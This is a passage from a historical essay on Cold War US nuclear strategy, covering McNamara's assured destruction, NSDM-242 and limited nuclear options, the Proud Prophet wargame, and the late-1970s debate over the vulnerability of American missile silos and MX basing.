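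Thirty percent of the Soviet population was about 65 million people, fewer than SIOP-62's alert force alone would have killed. The figures reflected McNamara's judgment of what would deter Soviet leaders, and a different secretary might have chosen others. In practice, they gave him a point at which to stop adding weapons. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967), he said that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union, averaging more than a megaton each, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American alert forces then carried more than 2,200 weapons. By this standard, several hundred more missiles added little to deterrence, no matter how many Soviet silos they could hit.

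McNamara was still willing to spend some money on damage limitation, but he no longer made it the main reason for buying weapons. In theory, assured destruction also removed the pressure to strike first that came with counterforce.

### Where the weapons were aimed

The new standard governed how many weapons the United States bought, but the military still aimed them much as before. McNamara acknowledged this inside the government, writing in the 1963 memorandum that his calculation was "not a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine in the event deterrence fails." The Joint Chiefs had already described their changes for the next plan, SIOP-64, as minor. SIOP-63, with its high priority for military targets and its preemptive options, continued to shape American war plans until the mid-1970s.

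Even senior officers had trouble piecing together McNamara's views. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, General Earle Wheeler, who succeeded Taylor as chairman in 1964, asked for McNamara's "fragmented" quotations to be assembled into a single philosophy. Wheeler's list of topics included assured destruction versus damage limiting and "withholding as a bargaining lever."

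McNamara later claimed, in an oral history interview for the Pentagon, that he had never intended a shift to counterforce. This is hard to reconcile with his 1961 memorandum, which called for aiming the first retaliatory salvo at Soviet forces, partly to limit damage. But the claim is partly true, since about four-fifths of SIOP-62's aim points were military before he changed anything, and his main contribution was the option of not attacking cities. He made a similar point to Alsop in 1962, complaining that the press had overplayed the no-cities passage and that it described "only one of a series of options."

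The gap between policy and plan lasted because almost no civilian examined the plan. The Omaha staff worked far from Washington, and Burr writes that Pentagon civilians gained some control over its work only in the mid-1980s. When Nixon administration officials began asking for smaller nuclear options, the plan was still built around SIOP-63's massive attacks.

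## The Schlesinger doctrine and limited nuclear options

Although planners had spent a decade adding options to the main American war plan, the smallest attack a president could order from it in 1973 still used 2,500 warheads, more than the 1,685 carried by the alert force in 1961. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built a force that could survive an American attack and then destroy the United States. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, worried about what a president would do if the Soviets fired a few missiles at a few bases, perhaps by accident. He could send thousands of warheads and lose American cities to the Soviet response, or he could do nothing. In 1970 Nixon publicly called for other choices, as Drell and von Hippel recount in *Limited Nuclear War* (1976).

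A Soviet leader could see the same dilemma. If he expected an American president to prefer inaction to national suicide, a small attack might look safe. The threat of massive retaliation still deterred a massive attack, but it was less believable as a response to a smaller one.

### From the Foster panel to NSDM-242

John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, led a study of the problem in 1972. The following year he chaired a wider working group, with members from the CIA and the Joint Staff, which reported in June. According to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the group found that public accounts of American policy still did not match the war plan, which mainly targeted military forces. It proposed four classes of attack.

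| Class | Targets | When planners would prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Major Attack Option | The Soviet Union or China, with or without their allies, on a massive scale | In advance |
| Selected Attack Option | One region or one type of military target, on a moderate scale | In advance, as a detachable part of a major attack |
| Limited Nuclear Option | Usually a smaller set, chosen to suit a crisis nobody had foreseen | In advance, during the crisis or during the war |
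| Regional Nuclear Option | Enemy forces attacking in one theater, using weapons already there | In outline beforehand, in detail shortly before use |

A limited nuclear option is a strike on a small set of targets, meant to coerce the enemy while the rest of the force stays in reserve. The working group expected planners to assemble some of these strikes quickly from pieces of the larger plans. A new system in Minuteman launch centers helped by letting crews reset a missile's targets in 36 minutes, according to Drell and von Hippel.

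The group also suggested giving Soviet land-based missiles the lowest priority if the United States struck second, presumably because many silos would already be empty, and a higher priority if it struck first. This supports the claim by Wohlstetter and Schelling that weapons for destroying missiles are most valuable to the side that shoots first.

James Schlesinger, a former RAND strategist, became secretary of defense in July 1973, endorsed the report and sent it to Kissinger that month. He announced the change of strategy on January 10, 1974, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterforce Ten Years Later*. Nixon signed the directive a week later. Payne and Costlow (2023) give its title as *Policy for Planning the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, but it is better known as National Security Decision Memorandum 242, or NSDM-242. In his annual report that March, Schlesinger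 wrote that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender," a phrase that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) highlights. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), dated April 3, passed the new policy to the military. The working group had estimated that turning it into operational plans would take another two years.

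In a report published by the State Department, Carter administration officials who reviewed NSDM-242 called it a major step. NSDM-242 was the first single national policy covering both long-range nuclear weapons and those based in theaters such as Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), which favors the doctrine, traces it directly from the Foster study through NSDM-242 to Carter's directive PD-59 and its Reagan-era successor.

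The war plan itself changed less smoothly. Burr writes that the planners in Omaha worked without reference to Carter's and Reagan's guidance on limited options and sparing cities. A president who asked for a small strike in the early 1980s might therefore have found that the plan lacked options his own directive called for.

### A strike as a message

The theory behind limited options owes much to Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an enemy from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make the enemy do something or stop what it is already doing. A country can deter by making a threat and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to act and keep up the pressure until the enemy gives way. Schelling thought compellence was generally harder because the enemy has to back down publicly and may not know how much it must concede before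 the pressure ends.

A threat also needs a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person believes he won't be shot for standing still. In a nuclear war, the attacker would have to convey both largely through the attack itself. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, in which enemies who cannot negotiate freely reach an understanding by watching what the other does and refrains from doing. They tend to settle on limits that both can recognize without discussion, such as a river, a national border or the absence of a particular weapon. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised the Kennedy administration to choose targets for a limited nuclear strike based on what Soviet leaders would infer from them rather than their tactical importance. Proposals for graded attacks on AI projects also depend on the side under attack making a similar inference.

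The Foster group turned these ideas into planning rules. The United States would attack only a few targets within clear boundaries, such as the enemy forces in one area. As in McNamara's no-cities doctrine, it would hold back enough weapons to destroy what the enemy's leaders valued most. Those weapons had to be able to survive a long war, or American commanders would feel pressure to use them early. The United States would also spare the enemy's national command, communications and surveillance systems so that Soviet leaders could see that the attack was limited, restrain their own forces and negotiate. It would then pause to give them time to reconsider.

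The promise matters as much as the threat, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a Soviet leader has seized part of West Germany. He rates the harm to him from general nuclear war at 100 and from withdrawing at 20. He thinks fighting on carries a 10 percent chance of general war and withdrawing carries none. The expected harm from fighting on is then only 10, compared with 20 from withdrawing, so he fights on.

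Now the United States carries out a limited strike, which raises the chance of general war if he continues to 50 percent. If he trusts the Americans to show restraint, he may put the chance of general war after a withdrawal at 10 percent. His total expected loss is then 30 if he withdraws and 50 if he fights on, so he withdraws. But if he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the Americans will keep escalating even after he pulls back, his expected loss from withdrawing rises to 60, and he fights on. The strike and the danger of defying it are the same in both cases, so his choice depends on whether he believes that complying will make him safe.

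He could also launch a large attack of his own. In the earlier example, the threshold for striking first fell from 90 to 40 percent once each side could destroy the other's weapons. A leader whose army has just been hit by American warheads could easily reach that threshold. Limited strikes are therefore safest between countries whose forces are hard to destroy, which is a reason not to combine them with better counterforce weapons.

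The Foster group partly recognized this, judging that the risk of losing control was higher if an attack was large, hit a superpower's homeland or targeted strategic forces. But Schlesinger's public case for flexibility included strikes on military installations inside the Soviet Union, and he and other defense officials soon argued for new missiles that could destroy hardened silos.

### How many people a limited attack would kill

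A strike that kills millions of people cannot convey restraint. On March 4, 1974, Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet counterforce attack on the United States might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Several senators doubted the estimate, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked how the Pentagon had arrived at it.

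On September 11, Schlesinger returned to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with computer calculations, published in *Briefing on counterforce attacks* (1974). In the main case, the Soviet Union fired a one-megaton warhead at each of the 1,054 American land-based missile silos. The calculations put civilian deaths at about 800,000, assuming that extensive civil defense was available and people used it. That is roughly twice the number of Americans who died in World War II, but far fewer than most people imagined a nuclear war would kill. Schlesinger concluded that nobody could dismiss limited attacks as unlikely by assuming they would cause massive civilian deaths.

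The committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, to check the Pentagon's casualty estimates. OTA convened a panel under Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to a committee letter in OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. In February 1975, the panel reported that the estimates were "substantially too low" and that the Pentagon had paid too little attention to the intermediate and long-term effects of the explosions. The panel also observed that the imagined attack was evidently not designed to destroy as many American missiles as possible, and asked how much military damage it would do. If the attack would do little, Soviet commanders would have little reason to order it, and a low casualty estimate for it would not be very informative.

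Most deaths from an attack on silos would come from fallout, because few people live close to the missile fields. A warhead that explodes at ground level melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with radioactive material and rise about eight miles. The larger particles come down within a day or so, over an area stretching hundreds of miles downwind. The death toll therefore depends heavily on details that are easy to choose conveniently:

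- **Height of burst.** The Pentagon found that a one-megaton warhead was about as effective against a silo at its best altitude, around 1,000 feet, as on the ground. But ground bursts could kill four times as many people through fallout, and they place less demand on accuracy, which gives an attacker a reason to prefer them.
- **Wind.** For one hypothetical attack, typical March winds produced three times as many casualties as typical June winds.
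- **Shelter.** People who stayed indoors or in basements would receive much less radiation, but only if they had enough warning and supplies to stay there. Four days after fallout arrived, about 40 percent of the eventual dose would still be to come.

If the effects of burst height and wind multiplied, those two choices alone could change the fallout toll by a factor of twelve. Drell and von Hippel give the example of two one-megaton ground bursts on each of the 150 silos at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. With an average wind of 20 miles per hour, fallout would kill people indoors as far away as the border between Illinois and Indiana.

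The Pentagon reran its calculations and in July 1975 reported final estimates of 3 million to 16 million deaths from an attack on American strategic forces. Even the lowest is nearly four times the earlier figure of 800,000, though the two do not describe exactly the same attack. Later independent models gave 13 million to 34 million deaths for a similar attack, depending on the wind and on assumptions about burns and radiation.

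Widening the attack beyond missile silos would add blast deaths. OTA's 1979 report noted that many bomber and submarine bases are near cities. An attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects, and one on the submarine support base near Charleston would endanger more than 200,000.

Drell, a physicist, had served on the OTA panel, and von Hippel had worked on a separate analysis for the Senate committee. They concluded that an attack small enough to spare civilians would be militarily insignificant. Seriously damaging American strategic forces would require a larger attack, which would kill civilians in very large numbers and still leave the United States able to retaliate massively.

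This is a strong argument against a limited war between missile fields but a weaker one against the small strikes Schelling had in mind, because a strike meant as a message does not have to accomplish much militarily. A handful of weapons on an isolated airfield might kill relatively few people and still frighten Soviet leaders badly. But the Foster group wanted its regional strikes to stop an advancing army as well as send a message, and a strike strong enough to do that in central Europe would be harder to recognize as restrained.

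### Whether Soviet leaders would recognize the restraint

Soviet leaders publicly rejected limited nuclear war. The Foster group reported that Soviet doctrine disavowed small nuclear attacks and called for attacks across the whole European theater if Soviet leaders believed that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Under that doctrine, NATO's preparations would trigger the Soviet attack before the United States had hit any of its carefully chosen targets.

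NATO would have found it hard to keep its preparations short. The group described American procedures for releasing theater nuclear weapons as cumbersome and time-consuming, and noted that senior officials had never practiced them. In some circumstances, NATO governments would also have had to consult one another. The delay would have given Soviet intelligence more time to detect the preparations, which would have increased the incentive for Soviet commanders to preempt.

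Public doctrine is imperfect evidence of what a government would do. A state has good reason to threaten an all-out response to any nuclear attack, because the threat helps deter one, but it may decide differently once its own cities are at risk. The Foster group assumed that every participant would accept only limited losses. It admitted that its approach might fail if the enemy would accept any loss or could not pause to reconsider. No American could know whether the Soviet leadership fit the group's assumption, so a president would have had to find out by carrying out a limited strike.

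The limits were also ambiguous. Schelling had pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule for two armies to settle on, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Similarly, the line between using no nuclear weapons and using one is easy to see, but there is no equally obvious line between ten and fifty. An American planner might regard five bases as a firm limit, while a Soviet officer might take the strike on them for the start of a larger attack.

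Both sides also needed working command systems. The Foster group's rule against attacking the Soviet national command partly met this need, but its regional options included bases in the rear, where local headquarters and communications were likely to be. The group acknowledged deficiencies in American surveillance, warning, command and communications, and wrote that the new policy made fixing them more urgent. Washington had a hot line to Moscow but none to Beijing, although the group expected a limited strike on China to carry much less risk of escalation than one on the Soviet Union.

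The rule sparing Soviet commanders applied only while the war stayed limited. In a major attack, the United States planned to destroy the political leadership and its means of control. Soviet leaders who feared that the fighting was about to spread would therefore have had to decide quickly, before they lost the ability to give orders. This use-or-lose pressure on the command system would have worked against the pause that the theory required.

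### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, the Pentagon tested ideas of this kind in a secret wargame called Proud Prophet. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play. Schelling, who had proposed the game, directed the umpires. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that news of his involvement would influence the players or leak to the Soviets.

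*Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones in the Army War College's online journal War Room, gives the fullest account of the game in recent professional military literature. In this account, the simulated war began with a biological attack on Bonn and a Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery. The Soviet team replied in kind and the front stabilized, but both sides then used larger theater weapons against ports, bridges and other infrastructure. Each side explained its actions over a hot line, but neither believed the other. Strategic strikes on military targets followed, which also damaged cities. Weinberger finally ordered the massive attack that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage, and the game's death toll reached about half a billion.

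The American players had expected limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviets accept a ceasefire, but the Soviets did not accept one. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey afterward discarded several strategic concepts, including the early use of nuclear weapons. The official report concluded that signals that seem simple and clear to the sender are hard for the other side to understand, "even in a game."

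The game is limited evidence of how the Soviet Union would have behaved. Americans, including Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, played the Soviet side and followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. If those experts believed that the Soviets would not stop after a limited strike, the game was likely to reflect that belief. The game was also run only once, and a different opening or different players might have ended it earlier.

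The documentation is thin as well. The Pentagon declassified the official report with heavy redactions that remove the findings, so Jones relies mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with the game's organizer, Phillip Karber, and a New York Times article. Karber recalls that the Soviet side answered limited strikes with massive retaliation, but Jones's reconstruction shows both sides escalating in steps, with the Americans ordering the final massive strike. The public record is not enough to establish which side misread the other, or when.

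The game is better evidence about American decision-makers. The officials had a hot line and instructions to control escalation but still failed to do so, although nobody in the room was in physical danger. According to the National Security Archive (2016), NATO planners scripted a similar failure for an exercise that November, in which a limited nuclear attack did not halt the invasion and commanders went on to a larger nuclear attack.

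### Guarantees to allies

Schlesinger told critics in the 1970s that flexibility made American nuclear threats believable, especially on behalf of allies who already doubted them. The Foster group argued that the growth of a secure Soviet retaliatory force had further weakened allied confidence, and that the option of a small strike would make an American nuclear defense of Europe more credible. A president might well use ten weapons in a crisis in which he would never use 2,500. The group also thought that striking military targets was more humane than assured destruction.

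European governments still had reason to be uneasy. If the United States could fight a nuclear war with weapons based in Europe, it might confine the destruction to Europe. The Foster group foresaw this objection, and its members disagreed over whether to make regional options a separate category, because allies who learned of it might conclude that Washington was separating its fate from theirs. The strikes that seemed least likely to escalate were those outside both superpowers' homelands, and these would fall on allied or Warsaw Pact territory.

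Schlesinger could fairly say that planning a small strike did not oblige anyone to order it. Without such a plan, a president facing a limited attack would have to improvise a reply or choose between the extremes. Even a reader who expects most limited nuclear wars to escalate might want him to have the option. The objection is that having it could make him more willing to use it, or lead Soviet leaders to expect that he would. The Foster group concluded from its case studies that limited options would not in themselves increase either side's incentives for a large attack, but the studies were paper exercises by the officials proposing the change.

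The Foster group had said that existing forces could carry out much of the new policy, and had warned that advocates might use it to lobby for weapons of marginal value. But Kissinger's staff saw a political benefit in linking the policy to weapons. In a memorandum drafted for Nixon in late 1973 and published by the State Department, they wrote that the policy should strengthen the case for nuclear arms programs before Congress. On the day Nixon signed NSDM-242, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 191* (1974) ordered a study of which weapons to buy in support of the policy.

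Some senators suspected that the doctrine was meant to produce a first-strike capability. Harold Hughes of Iowa complained in Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* that it was either nothing new or the start of an arms race toward such a capability, which Schlesinger had ruled out at his confirmation hearings. Schlesinger maintained that neither superpower would be able to disarm the other for the "next several decades." The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted this judgment against him to argue that a new round of weapons was unnecessary. If he was right, more accurate missiles would not give the United States a usable first strike, but they would still give Soviet planners reason to worry about their silos, which held most of their long-range warheads.

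American silos were becoming vulnerable too. In 1973, the Foster group suggested that the United States might use its land-based missiles only for certain limited options, and so worry less about a Soviet ability to destroy them. Within three years, prominent critics of American policy were calling that ability the central danger to the country.

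## The window of vulnerability debate, 1976–1983

Paul Nitze, the best known of these critics, was a Democrat who had drafted the government's basic Cold War strategy paper in 1950 and later helped negotiate the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I. He feared a Soviet attack that spared American cities. In his scenario, Soviet warheads destroy nearly all the American land-based missiles in their silos. The president still has submarines at sea and the bombers that took off in time. But submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy a hardened silo, and bombers needed hours to reach their targets, so he cannot promptly destroy the missiles the Soviets have held back. He must either give in or attack Soviet cities, whose people may already have left or taken shelter, and then lose American cities to the remaining Soviet missiles.

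According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, a president was extremely unlikely to surrender. Nitze thought the scenario would harm the United States without a war. Soviet leaders had backed down over Cuba in 1962, when they were far weaker. If both governments knew how a nuclear exchange would end, he expected the Americans to back down next time and Moscow to take more risks in the meantime.

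Missiles with several warheads made it seem that the Soviets could attack American silos with a small part of their missile force. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes an assumption common in the late 1970s that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of their own 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles would deliver about two warheads to every American silo.

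A "window of vulnerability" is a period in which people believe that one side's forces are open to a disarming attack. Those who warned that American forces faced one expected it to open in the early 1980s and close later in the decade, when the United States would have new missiles. *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) noted that Henry Kissinger foresaw five to seven dangerous years. A temporary advantage loses value each year, which gives the side that holds it the preventive motive to act before it expires.

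### Nitze's campaign

Nitze made the argument in the January 1976 issue of Foreign Affairs. He wanted "strategic stability," by which he meant a low chance of nuclear war and a low chance that either side could use its nuclear arms to apply decisive pressure elsewhere. He wrote that the United States had chosen to improve its technology rather than enlarge its forces, hoping that the Soviets would stop at parity, but they had kept building. He charted each side's throw-weight, the payload its missiles can carry, and predicted an immense Soviet advantage within ten years. He and others also compared the throw-weight each side would have left after an initial attack, since the side with more could go on threatening the other.

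The argument also depended on Soviet civil defense. In July 1976, Nitze told the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter and his advisers that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, replied that this was a worst case built on doubtful assumptions about Soviet shelters and American targeting. Opening a congressional hearing that year, a member spoke of growing rumors of a "civil defense gap" and complained that the experts completely disagreed. A 1980 intelligence estimate that Podvig cites concluded that the American submarine and bomber forces could each destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value. Both figures could be right, because a government can evacuate people but not factories. Calculations of surviving warheads could not show whether Soviet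 leaders would accept the loss of their industry, because that depended on their values.

Nitze found a more influential outlet for his views as a member of Team B. Warnke (2019) recalls in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that Albert Wohlstetter had laid the groundwork in 1974 by challenging the conventional view that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then overreacted. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let Team B, a panel of outside experts, examine the same raw intelligence as the government's own analysts. In a report written by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, the panel accused the analysts of years of faulty assumptions and concluded that Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability. Its conclusions leaked soon after Carter won the election. Official estimates then moved toward Team B's view of Soviet aims, describing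 a government that intended to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war."

Carter gave Nitze no post, and Nitze put his energy into the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials who wanted higher defense spending. In August 1977 he told Brown that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was distinctly different from one with those numbers reversed, and that the United States would act differently in the two cases. Brown disagreed, doubting that anyone could tell such catastrophes apart in advance when the estimates were so uncertain. Kahn and Jervis also disagreed with each other on this question.

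The debate peaked over SALT II, which Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Nitze objected that the treaty left the Soviets with about 300 very large missiles and did nothing about throw-weight. That September he wrote to Senator Frank Church that a Soviet first strike would destroy roughly 90 percent of American land-based missiles, 35 percent of submarine missiles and half the bombers, while using about 35 percent of the warheads on Soviet land-based missiles. Most senators could not check these figures because they had no access to the war plans. But even on Nitze's figures, 65 percent of the submarine missiles would have survived. American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads by 1983, so a similar attack then would have left more than 3,000, though each had a yield far below a megaton.

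After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Nitze regarded the invasion as proof that nuclear strength had emboldened Moscow. The biography suggests instead that Brezhnev acted out of something closer to desperation, because he feared an American-friendly government on his border and had concluded from NATO's decision to deploy new missiles in Europe that détente was dead. Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee on the Present Danger, quoted Nitze in a campaign speech in August 1980 and said that the nuclear balance was moving against the United States. He defeated Carter that November.

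### The silo calculation

Behind the politics lay a short formula. A missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the median miss distance, so half of its warheads land closer to the target than this and half land farther away. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and it depends on the size of the explosion and the hardness of the silo. The probability that an arriving warhead destroys its target is

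1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the probability is one half. Because the ratio is squared, the probability is very sensitive to accuracy. Halving the CEP raises it as much as doubling the lethal radius, which would take a warhead about eight times as powerful.

Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, four warheads in five work, and the lethal radius is 280 meters. With a CEP of 250 meters, a working warhead has a 58 percent chance of destroying its silo, or 46 percent after allowing for failures. Each silo has a 54 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 29 percent chance of surviving both, so about 287 silos remain. With a CEP of 500 meters, a working warhead has only a 20 percent chance of destroying its silo, and about 712 silos remain.

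The missiles, warheads and silos are the same in both cases. A 250-meter difference in the median miss distance (CEP), over a flight of many thousands of kilometers, determines whether the attacker destroys most of the force or less than a third of it. American analysts could count Soviet silos from satellite photographs but had to infer the CEP, so the claim that the United States was in danger depended on an intelligence estimate of the number hardest to observe.

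### Objections at the time

Many experts accepted that the silos were becoming vulnerable but still rejected the scenario. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote to Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski in 1978 that the problem was "unpleasantly real" but that Nitze's scenarios were highly implausible. The silos held less than a third of American long-range warheads, and a Soviet planner had to worry about the rest.

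A Soviet attacker would also have had to decide which targets to hit first. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, later described the dilemma. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while missiles from Soviet silos took much longer to arrive. If the Soviets timed the attacks to land together, the launch of the land-based missiles would give the bombers enough warning to take off. If they launched everything together, nuclear explosions would destroy the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any warhead reached a silo, and the Americans could launch their missiles in the interval. By then the president would know that an attack had begun without having to rely on radar.

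Warheads could also disable one another, which planners call fratricide. The blast, radiation and debris from the first explosion at a silo can destroy or deflect the next warhead. Waiting for the cloud to clear avoids this but gives the other side time to launch a surviving missile. The simple formula leaves out fratricide and treats the two warheads as independent.

John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin argued in *Strategic Vulnerability* (International Security, 1976) that such uncertainties mattered even more because an attacker could never rehearse. No one had fired hundreds of missiles at once, on wartime trajectories, at real silos. Podvig notes that the Soviet accuracy tests covered about 6,300 kilometers, but the American missile fields were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away. An unsuspected guidance error could push every warhead off in the same direction. In the example with a CEP of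 250 meters, 287 silos would survive if the two warheads aimed at each silo failed independently and 535 if they always failed together, but Soviet leaders could not learn which figure was right without starting a nuclear war.

Leitenberg (2026), who surveyed more than 40 models of such exchanges, points out that these difficulties constrained Soviet forces in exactly the same way as they constrained American counterforce. More American missiles would therefore have survived to be used, which weakens a common American complaint of the time.

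Jervis objected to the scenario's ending because both sides' cities would still be vulnerable. In a June 1980 article, "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter," he argued that a lead in surviving missiles brings a political gain only if the winner's cities survive too, which Soviet leaders could not count on. Nitze answered that Jervis assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Nitze had less evidence on this central point than his confidence suggested. Although *Soviet Vulnerabilities* considered the Western assessment of the arms competition easy to defend, it called the window thesis "exclusively Western" and said that no one could cite a Soviet authority in support of it.

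Nitze saw the connection with first-strike stability. In 1978 he compared the missile fields to the mobilization plans of 1914, when each European power had to move fast because its rivals were moving. He wrote that a force is inherently unstable in a similar way if an enemy can destroy it with only part of his own force.

One way to protect exposed silos is to fire their missiles before the enemy's warheads land, and by the late 1970s the main American war plan included this option. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, objected in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019). He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions might destroy American warheads arriving later. Fear of losing the missiles had produced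 the kind of hair-trigger rule that Schelling had warned about, even though the submarines gave the president good reason to wait.

### What the archives showed

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser on defense industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. His papers, which reached the Hoover Institution at Stanford after the Cold War, contained Soviet figures for missile accuracy, and Podvig compared these with the American estimates. The last column of the table below uses the same illustrative assumptions as before: a lethal radius of 280 meters, 80 percent reliability and two warheads for each of 1,000 silos.

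| Soviet missiles | Figures from | CEP | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, from 1974 | US intelligence before Team B | 470 m | 682 |
| | US intelligence after Team B | about 400 m | 592 |
| | Soviet records | 650–700 m | 816–839 |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | US intelligence | 220–280 m | 212–360 |
| | Soviet records | 350–430 m | 509–634 |

Team B had pushed the estimate in the wrong direction, but its direct effect was modest. The more damaging mistake came after October 1977, when the Soviets began testing improved versions of their existing missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, which they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s, and assumed they had that generation's accuracy. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 meters until 1983, and it deployed them in 1988.

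US intelligence reported in 1981 that two Soviet warheads had a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, rising to about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. An earlier projection left just 17 of 1,000 silos standing by 1988. Podvig recalculated these figures from Soviet data and found that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the level US intelligence had reported in 1981. He therefore overstates his case in writing that it "never" had the capability to destroy most of the Minuteman force, since 75 percent is most of it, but his conclusion holds for the years when the window was supposedly open. He adds that simple models like his tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker could achieve, but the gap between the American and Soviet figures is large enough that some error would not close it.

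The biography of Nitze still says that the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, gave Moscow a first-strike capability it could exploit in a crisis. Podvig's accuracy figures are strong evidence against this claim.

Soviet silos turned out to be weaker than American ones. Outside analysts working from an official NATO target list had put their hardness at 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even 15,000 to 25,000. According to the Kataev papers, the strongest could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and about 40 percent of the 1,400 silos had hardly been strengthened. American intelligence had estimated that about 650 Soviet missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number at about 300 in 1979 and falling, as the United States deployed more accurate missiles with larger warheads. Soviet leaders thus had more reason than American leaders to fear for their land-based missiles,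 which also carried a larger share of their country's warheads.

Soviet intentions are harder to establish. Podvig finds that the program concentrated on retaliation. Designers hardened missiles and their electronics so that crews could launch within three minutes of an attack on the silo, and they worked for years on missiles that could move by road or rail. In 1980 the government shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, though it resumed the work in 1984. Shelving it was an odd decision for a state seeking a first strike. Much of this evidence comes from one official's papers, and protected missiles would also be useful to a government that planned to strike first and wanted a reserve. But retired Soviet officers gave similar accounts in interviews, and Podvig found no document that listed a first strike on the United States as an objective.

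In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, officials recalled that satellite photographs showed American silos with relatively poor cover, close to one another and to their launch control center. Americans saw this exposure as their own weakness, but the Soviet high command concluded that weapons so exposed must be meant for a first strike. Wohlstetter had predicted in 1958 that a Soviet planner would draw this conclusion about the missiles in Europe.

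### Where to put the MX

The United States responded with the MX, a missile with ten warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. It could close the gap in counterforce weapons, but it needed a base that could survive a Soviet attack. In his 1976 article, Nitze had proposed building many cheap shelters and moving fewer missiles among them at random. Carter adopted a plan of this type in 1979, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Aiming two warheads at every shelter would have taken 9,200 warheads, and the Soviet land-based force carried about 5,000 even in 1983. But the plan needed a vast area of land and met strong local opposition. The Soviets could also add warheads if no treaty stopped them, and it was not clear that a new shelter would cost less than the warhead aimed at it.

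Reagan dropped the shelters and in 1982 proposed the opposite, closely spaced basing. The Air Force would put 100 missiles in 100 new, extremely hard silos, so close together that attacking warheads would destroy one another. No one fully understood this effect, known as fratricide, and engineers had yet to demonstrate the hardening the plan required. The plan failed in Congress, and Scowcroft told WGBH that it left a feeling of rancor toward the Defense Department.

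On January 3, 1983, Reagan established the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, led by Scowcroft, to review the MX and its alternatives (letter, Reagan Library, 1983). Its members included Nitze's ally James Woolsey, and Brown, Kissinger and Schlesinger served as senior counselors. In its April report, the commission accepted the technical premise of Nitze's scenario, judging that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of their land-based force. But the commission saw no need for an urgent remedy, because an attacker could not take both the silos and the bombers by surprise, and the submarines would remain very hard to find. The members argued that the country had made the problem nearly insoluble by requiring land-based missiles to be able to survive entirely on their own.

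For the longer term, the commission wanted to make each target less valuable. It recommended a single-warhead missile weighing about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 tons for the MX. The Air Force could move such missiles on hardened vehicles. The commission also partly blamed earlier arms control treaties that limited launchers, which satellites could count, for encouraging both sides to put as many warheads as possible on each missile.

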